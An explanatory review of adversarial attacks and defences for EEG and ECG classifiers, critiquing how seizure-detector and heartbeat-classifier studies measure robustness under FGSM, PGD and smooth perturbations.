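*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* reports accuracy under attack that may not measure robustness. Its network classifies pictures of EEG spectra, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. Accuracy is 88.2% on clean pictures and averages 99.97% under FGSM, including 99.94% with an epsilon of 0.5. If that epsilon applies to the scaled pixels, 99.94% cannot be the robust accuracy. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn every picture the same uniform grey, and with four equally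 common classes, no classifier could then be right more than about a quarter of the time. FGSM failed to find such a perturbation. The paper describes PGD but reports results only for FGSM. It also splits the data into ten parts and combines ten networks, each trained on a different nine of those parts. If the test pictures came from the same ten parts, each picture was in the training data of nine of the networks.

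### An audit of four seizure detectors

Mohammadi and Zarei scored seizures and alarms instead of single windows, which brings their test closer to what a hospital would notice. They used three public EEG collections:

- TUSZ, from Temple University Hospital, with 43 people, 128 hours and 340 seizures in the part reserved for testing.
- Siena, with 14 people, 141 hours and 47 seizures.
- CHB-MIT, with 23 young patients, 983 hours and 200 seizures.

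They tested a detector on a collection only if the detector had never trained on those recordings and their channels could be converted exactly to the ones it expects. Eight of the 12 detector-collection pairs met both conditions. The detectors range from EEGNet, with 1,649 weights, to SeizureTransformer, with 44 million.

An alarm counts as correct if it overlaps a seizure, with a tolerance of 30 seconds before and 60 seconds after. Sensitivity is the share of seizures detected, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and F1 combines the two:

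$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{sensitivity} \times \text{precision}}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{precision}}.$$

Recordings from one person resemble each other, so Mohammadi and Zarei computed confidence intervals by resampling people rather than individual recordings. They did this 2,000 times, using the same people for the clean and altered runs. Besides FGSM, they tested 30 ordinary disturbances, such as noise, lost electrodes and different filters. The table shows the change in F1 under white noise at 20 dB and under FGSM. The FGSM percentages give epsilon as a share of each channel's standard deviation.

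| Detector | Collection | Clean F1 | Noise | Decrease 1% | Decrease 5% | Decrease 10% | Increase 1% | Increase 5% | Increase 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | TUSZ | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.21 | −0.56 | −0.51 | −0.17 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| EEGNet | TUSZ | 0.57 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.53 | −0.57 | −0.03 | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| EEGWaveNet | TUSZ | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.14 | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
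| EventNet | TUSZ | 0.71 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.43 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| EEGNet | Siena | 0.51 | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.45 |
| EEGWaveNet | Siena | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| EventNet | Siena | 0.46 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.25 | −0.38 | −0.12 | −0.35 | −0.39 |
| EEGNet | CHB-MIT | 0.09 | 0.00 | +0.07 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

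The noise cost at most 0.03, although it was somewhat stronger than the 5% perturbation even after filtering.

Detectors with a low F1 on clean data had little room to get worse, which explains much of EEGWaveNet's apparent robustness. Its majority vote may also have made the attack less effective. EEGNet improved on CHB-MIT under the weakest "decrease" attack. It raised 74 false alarms a day there without an attack, so an attack that suppresses alarms could remove more false ones than real ones.

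The two directions of attack produced different clinical failures. With an epsilon of 5%, the "decrease" attack lowered the share of TUSZ seizures detected from 57% to 4% for SeizureTransformer and from 58% to 2% for EEGNet. Mohammadi and Zarei call this silent failure, because a ward would only notice that the system had become quieter. The "increase" attack raised SeizureTransformer's false alarms from 17 to 243 a day, or about one every six minutes. On Siena, EEGNet's false alarms rose to as much as 34 times the clean rate.

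F1 understates how bad so many alarms are. SeizureTransformer's F1 fell by only 0.29 because its alarms counted as detecting 96% of seizures. The timing of the alarms shows that such detections have little value. On CHB-MIT, the share of EEGNet's detections that came before the seizure rose from 23% to as much as 96%, as would be expected from an alarm that sounds all the time.

Suppression also delayed the remaining detections. In the worst case, SeizureTransformer's median delay rose from 9 to 71 seconds. The extra minute matters because doctors treat a convulsive seizure that lasts five minutes as an emergency. The 71-second figure is uncertain, though. It must come from the 10% attack, since delays were shorter at smaller epsilons, and at 10% the model detected only about 37 of the 340 seizures. Only 12% of its alarms were correct, so some of the late detections may have been false alarms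 that happened to overlap a seizure.

Mohammadi and Zarei also tested whether dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could help reveal an attack. They kept it on after training in the two detectors that use it, ran each detector five times and measured how often the runs agreed. Ordinary false alarms usually recurred, with an average agreement of 0.76 for SeizureTransformer and at least 0.95 for EEGNet. For alarms that FGSM had provoked with an epsilon of 5% or more, average agreement was only 0.01 to 0.11. This looks like a promising way to recognize an attack, but the same pattern would appear if the five runs had used the unaltered EEG, and the description of the software doesn't rule that out. The attack also wasn't designed to fool the detectors with dropout on.

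Mohammadi and Zarei had a ten-step PGD attack ready but did not run it because it takes about eight times as much computation, so their one-step results are only a lower bound on vulnerability. The "decrease" attack is meant to suppress alarms, but one row of the table shows that doubling epsilon from 5% to 10% made it weaker against SeizureTransformer. Detections rose from 4% to 11% of seizures, and false alarms rose from 10 to 50 a day. The single step had evidently gone past the most damaging perturbations, so PGD would probably have done more harm.

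### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training replaces each training window with a perturbed version that the current network finds especially hard. Formally, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize the largest loss an attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{|\delta_{c,t}|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta,\ y_i).$$

The maximization step in adversarial training is an ordinary attack, usually PGD. The developer then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed windows and attacks the updated network. With ten-step PGD, each update takes about 11 forward and backward passes instead of one.

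A linear classifier shows how epsilon affects what the network learns. Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, so that $ys$ is positive when the score $s$ is on the correct side. The worst perturbation changes it to

$$ys - \varepsilon\sum_{c,t}|w_{c,t}|.$$

Each weight $w$ therefore lets an attacker reduce the margin by $\varepsilon|w|$. If the average values of a sample in the two classes are $m$ above and $m$ below their midpoint, using that sample adds $m|w|$ to the average margin, so it is worth using only if $m$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. Suppose one class of ECG has a P wave 0.1 mV high and the other has none. With an epsilon of 0.05 mV, an attacker can lower the wave and raise the flat stretch until both are 0.05 mV high. Training at that epsilon teaches the classifier to ignore the P wave, even though a cardiologist relies on it.

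Training with a small epsilon may give a classifier little protection against larger perturbations. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, trained a heartbeat classifier with an epsilon of 0.1. Its accuracy was 92.4% on clean heartbeats and 85.3% under PGD with that epsilon, but fell to 53.3% at 0.2 and 23.2% at 0.3.

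The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy varies widely. In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024), it lowered clean accuracy by half a point on single-lead ECGs with four classes, but by 22 points on 12-lead ECGs with nine classes. Wiedeman and Wang attribute the larger drop to the larger input, which they think needs a much larger network. However, Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, trained on smooth attacks against 12-lead ECGs from PTB-XL and got an F1 of 0.795 on clean recordings, compared with 0.796 for ordinary training, so input size cannot be the whole explanation. The number of classes, the epsilon and the type of attack may all matter.

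### Adapting the training to EEG

Adversarial training for EEG also has to work despite large differences between people. Li, Yu and colleagues (2022) knew of no defence designed for EEG, so in *Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* they compared five general forms of adversarial training on three EEG datasets.

Alignment-based adversarial training, which came later, makes the recordings more alike before perturbing them. In the usual form of alignment, the developer averages $XX^\top$ over a person's windows $X$ to get a matrix $\bar R$, then replaces each window with $\bar R^{-1/2}X$. Everyone's channels then have the same average variance and are, on average, uncorrelated with one another. *SAFE*, a later method from the same research group, builds on this work and reports that training on aligned EEG improved accuracy on both clean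 and attacked windows. An epsilon set after alignment differs in meaning from one set on the raw channels, because a perturbation $\eta$ of the aligned window corresponds to $\bar R^{1/2}\eta$ in the original. The change in one raw channel therefore depends on the changes in all the aligned ones.

To keep the EEG private, *SAFE* trains on each person's own device, which repeats three steps:

1. Perturb a batch of windows with one FGSM step.
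2. Shift the network's weights temporarily in the direction that raises the loss, by a fixed share of their size.
3. Compute the gradient there and use it to update the original weights.

A server then averages the weights from several devices and sends them back. The second step favours networks whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. *SAFE* also normalizes the signals inside the network using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, which helps it adjust to a new person without labelled EEG from them.

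On five datasets, *SAFE* had higher clean and robust accuracy than 14 other methods, including some that pool everyone's EEG in one place. The attacks included PGD and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Testing against these matters because *SAFE* trains with single-step perturbations, which can teach a network to resist only FGSM. However, its batch normalization lets an attacker who changes some windows in a batch shift the mean and standard deviation, which can alter the predictions for the other windows.

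### Limiting how fast the output can change

Developers can also make the network less sensitive to its input, either by adding a penalty on large input gradients to the training loss or by building layers whose output cannot change faster than their input. A function has a Lipschitz constant $K$ if changing each input value by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $K\varepsilon$. If $K$ is 1 for every class score, such a change can lower the winning score by at most $\varepsilon$ and raise any other by at most $\varepsilon$, so the prediction stays the same if the winning score leads every other score by more than $2\varepsilon$.

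Chen, Si and colleagues built their final layers from units that satisfy this condition. Each unit compares the features $f$ with stored values $w$ and outputs the largest difference plus a constant:

$$u(f) = \max_k |f_k - w_k| + b.$$

If no feature changes by more than 0.01, neither does the output. This guarantee doesn't extend to changes in the ECG, because the convolutional layers that compute the features have no such limit. A change of 0.01 in the ECG could change a feature by much more. The network also contains blocks that weaken features with little importance for the predicted class, and Chen, Si and colleagues trained it on PGD examples.

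The summary score is the square root of the product of clean accuracy and average accuracy under PGD over a range of epsilons. (The printed formula omits the square root, but the reported scores fit only if it is included.) On heartbeats from the MIT-BIH collection, the network scored 91.0%, compared with 88.6% and 79.9% for two methods that penalize sensitivity. On CPSC2018, a collection of 12-lead ECGs, it scored 83.0%, compared with 47.0% and 48.9%. The Lipschitz layers contributed less to this result than feature suppression did. With adversarial training, an ordinary residual network scored 31.9%. Adding only the Lipschitz layers raised the score to 50.3%, and adding only the suppression blocks raised it to 76.1%.

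The CPSC2018 result has several warning signs. Accuracy was 84.9% on clean ECGs and rose to 86.7% under FGSM with an epsilon of 0.01. PGD at the same epsilon left it at 84.9%, but momentum FGSM, a repeated attack that follows a running average of the gradients, lowered it to 61.3%. PGD had therefore missed many successful perturbations. Those perturbations are also allowed at larger epsilons, so robust accuracy at 0.1 is at most 61.3%, not the 74.7% reported for PGD. That correction alone lowers the summary score from 83.0% to about 74% at most. The two penalties were tested only against PGD and the smooth attack, so their true scores could also be lower, and the size of the network's lead is unknown.

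### Ensembles that fail in different ways

Wiedeman and Wang averaged the outputs of several networks and tried to make them learn different features, so that one perturbation would not fool them all. They used two methods, neither of which needs adversarial examples. Decorrelation adds a penalty when a linear formula can predict one network's features from another's, and partitioning gives the networks different frequency bands of the ECG. Each network took nearly six hours to train, and decorrelation added only about 10 minutes to that.

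They tested the ensembles on PhysioNet 2017, the single-lead collection that Han and colleagues used, and on CPSC2018. The table gives accuracy in per cent under ordinary PGD and under Han and colleagues' smooth attack. Epsilon is 0.05 for CPSC2018 and 50 for PhysioNet 2017, which is five times Han and colleagues' value.

| Data | Ensemble | Clean | PGD | Smooth attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2017 | ordinary | 83.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
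| PhysioNet 2017 | decorrelated | 84.4 | 15.1 | 12.1 |
| PhysioNet 2017 | decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| PhysioNet 2017 | adversarially trained | 83.4 | 53.3 | 59.2 |
| PhysioNet 2017 | decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1 | 58.6 | 62.4 |
| CPSC2018 | ordinary | 80.3 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| CPSC2018 | decorrelated | 79.7 | 13.3 | 6.9 |
| CPSC2018 | decorrelated and partitioned | 80.3 | 8.8 | 5.6 |
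| CPSC2018 | adversarially trained | 58.4 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| CPSC2018 | decorrelated and adversarially trained | 58.1 | 34.0 | 33.2 |

Different features alone gave little protection. Decorrelation was more useful on top of adversarial training, particularly on CPSC2018.

The main claim for the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble is that it is less confident when it is wrong. Wiedeman and Wang measure uncertainty as disagreement between the networks, calculated as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two networks each give 50% to both of two classes, this is zero because their predictions are identical, even though neither favors a class. If one gives 99% to the first class and the other gives 99% to the second, it is about 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69.

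They then count an outcome as good if the ensemble is either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. Under PGD with an epsilon of 50 on PhysioNet 2017, the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble scored 67.7%, the ordinary ensemble 17.5%, and the adversarially trained ensemble 57.2%. The decorrelated and partitioned ensemble was right only 5.6% of the time, so nearly all of its score comes from wrong answers marked as uncertain. That could still be useful if a clinician reviews every uncertain ECG, but the adversarially trained ensemble is clearly better where nobody does, as on most smartwatches.

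### Whether the attack takes the defence into account

A defence should be tested by an attacker who knows how it works. Wiedeman and Wang tested accuracy this way by attacking all the networks in an ensemble together. They also tested DVERGE, an existing method for diversifying ensembles, which its designers had evaluated against attackers without access to the networks. Under the joint attack on PhysioNet 2017, DVERGE kept 3.1% accuracy, almost the same as the ordinary ensemble. The uncertainty measure should be tested just as directly, with an attack that also pushes the networks to agree on the wrong class.

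The comparison in *CPR* is harder to judge. Jia and Liao tested several defences against smooth attacks on PTB-XL:

| Defence | Clean F1 | F1 under smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median smoothing of the ECG | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| Denoising | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on smooth attacks | 0.795 | 0.712 |

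Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the ECG and combines the answers. CPR has one encoder for the P wave, QRS complex and T wave and another for everything between them, and it classifies from the first encoder's output. Jia and Liao do not explain how the attack computed gradients through the median filter, the denoiser or the random noise. If the attack ignored any of these steps, the defence that relies on that step would look better than it is. Randomized smoothing's 0.632 is its score under one attack, not a proven minimum, although Jia and Liao describe the method as certified.

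### Smooth and unsmoothed attacks

Robustness to ordinary PGD should extend to smooth perturbations with the same epsilon, because every smooth perturbation within the per-sample bound is also available to an unrestricted attacker. The adversarially trained ensemble in the PhysioNet 2017 results follows this pattern, with 53.3% accuracy under PGD and 59.2% under the smooth attack. (On CPSC2018, that ensemble's figures for the two attacks are identical at all four epsilons, which may be a copying error.)

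The rule also provides a check on the attacks. If a smooth attack does more damage than PGD at the same epsilon, PGD missed a stronger perturbation. This happened to the ordinary ensemble on CPSC2018, where accuracy was 13.5% under PGD and 7.5% under the smooth attack. The smooth attack continues for 40 steps after PGD has finished, so PGD may have stopped too early.

Robustness to smooth perturbations does not necessarily bring robustness to PGD. A network trained on SCAR's smooth universal perturbation had almost no defence against PGD. The smooth training in *CPR* may have the same weakness, but Jia and Liao report no PGD results for it.

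### Ordinary artifacts

Resisting computed perturbations and coping with bad recordings are largely separate abilities. On TUSZ, the 5% attack lowered the F1 of SeizureTransformer and EEGNet by almost the same amount, but strong white noise at 5 dB lowered SeizureTransformer's F1 by 0.05 and EEGNet's by 0.32. Mohammadi and Zarei ranked all 36 disturbances by the damage they did to each detector, and the rankings agreed only moderately between detectors, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.71.

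Even among ordinary disturbances, a model's robustness to one is a poor predictor of its robustness to another. Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested EEG foundation models on people whose EEG was not in the training data. BrainOmni was the most resistant to noise. At −5 dB, where the noise has about three times the power of the EEG, it lost 6.3 points of balanced accuracy while the others lost 12 to 20. When the researchers set about half of the channels to zero, BrainOmni lost the most, at 12.8 points. It lost only 2.4 points when they removed those channels instead, so most of the loss came from the zeros rather than the missing EEG.

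The evidence for defences is thin. In Chen, Si and colleagues' tests, white noise lowered their network's accuracy on heartbeats by less than one point, but they gave no figure for an undefended network. Jia and Liao tested CPR on ECGs from another collection, Chapman-Shaoxing. It helped under attack, with an F1 of 0.437 compared with 0.392 for the undefended network. Without an attack, the two scored 0.541 and 0.546. Both scores were far below those on PTB-XL, so CPR did not prevent the drop in performance on ECGs from a different hospital.

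### Whether white-box tests are realistic

The usual objection to these tests is that hardly anyone in a clinic would have both the network's weights and a way to alter the signal. Someone with that much access to a hospital's computers could often change the diagnosis directly.

Fraud is the most plausible exception. Wiedeman and Wang point out that some clinicians already choose unnecessary diagnoses to increase their income, and that insurers may eventually require confirmation from an algorithm. Malware could then alter the ECG before analysis to produce a profitable result without changing the algorithm. An inspector would find an approved network and an ECG that looks normal. The fraudster would still need the network's weights or a good substitute network, so a white-box test shows the worst case for this threat rather than its likely success.

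The other reply, that the test measures a detector's margin, holds even without an attacker. Mohammadi and Zarei conclude from their audit that the margins are narrow compared with the natural variation of EEG. Wiedeman and Wang go further and say there is no guarantee that such perturbations will not occur naturally, for instance when recording conditions change.

Random noise would almost never line up with the gradient across thousands of samples, so the worry that it will act like an adversarial perturbation is exaggerated. Artifacts are less random, so they could push a signal in a harmful direction more often, but you can't tell from their size alone whether they will.

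In the audit, the weakest FGSM attack lowered SeizureTransformer's F1 on TUSZ by up to 0.21. On a channel with a standard deviation of 20 µV, that attack changes each reading by 0.2 µV. Rounding by a simulated 10-bit converter changes most readings by up to 0.1 µV, and F1 rose by 0.02 with the converter. (The same converter lowered EEGNet's F1 on Siena by 0.13, perhaps because it also cuts off everything beyond ±100 µV.) SeizureTransformer is therefore very sensitive to small changes in the direction that FGSM finds, but rounding errors half as large do not push the EEG in that direction. To learn how the detector will behave with its own amplifiers and electrodes, a hospital has to test the disturbances they cause directly.
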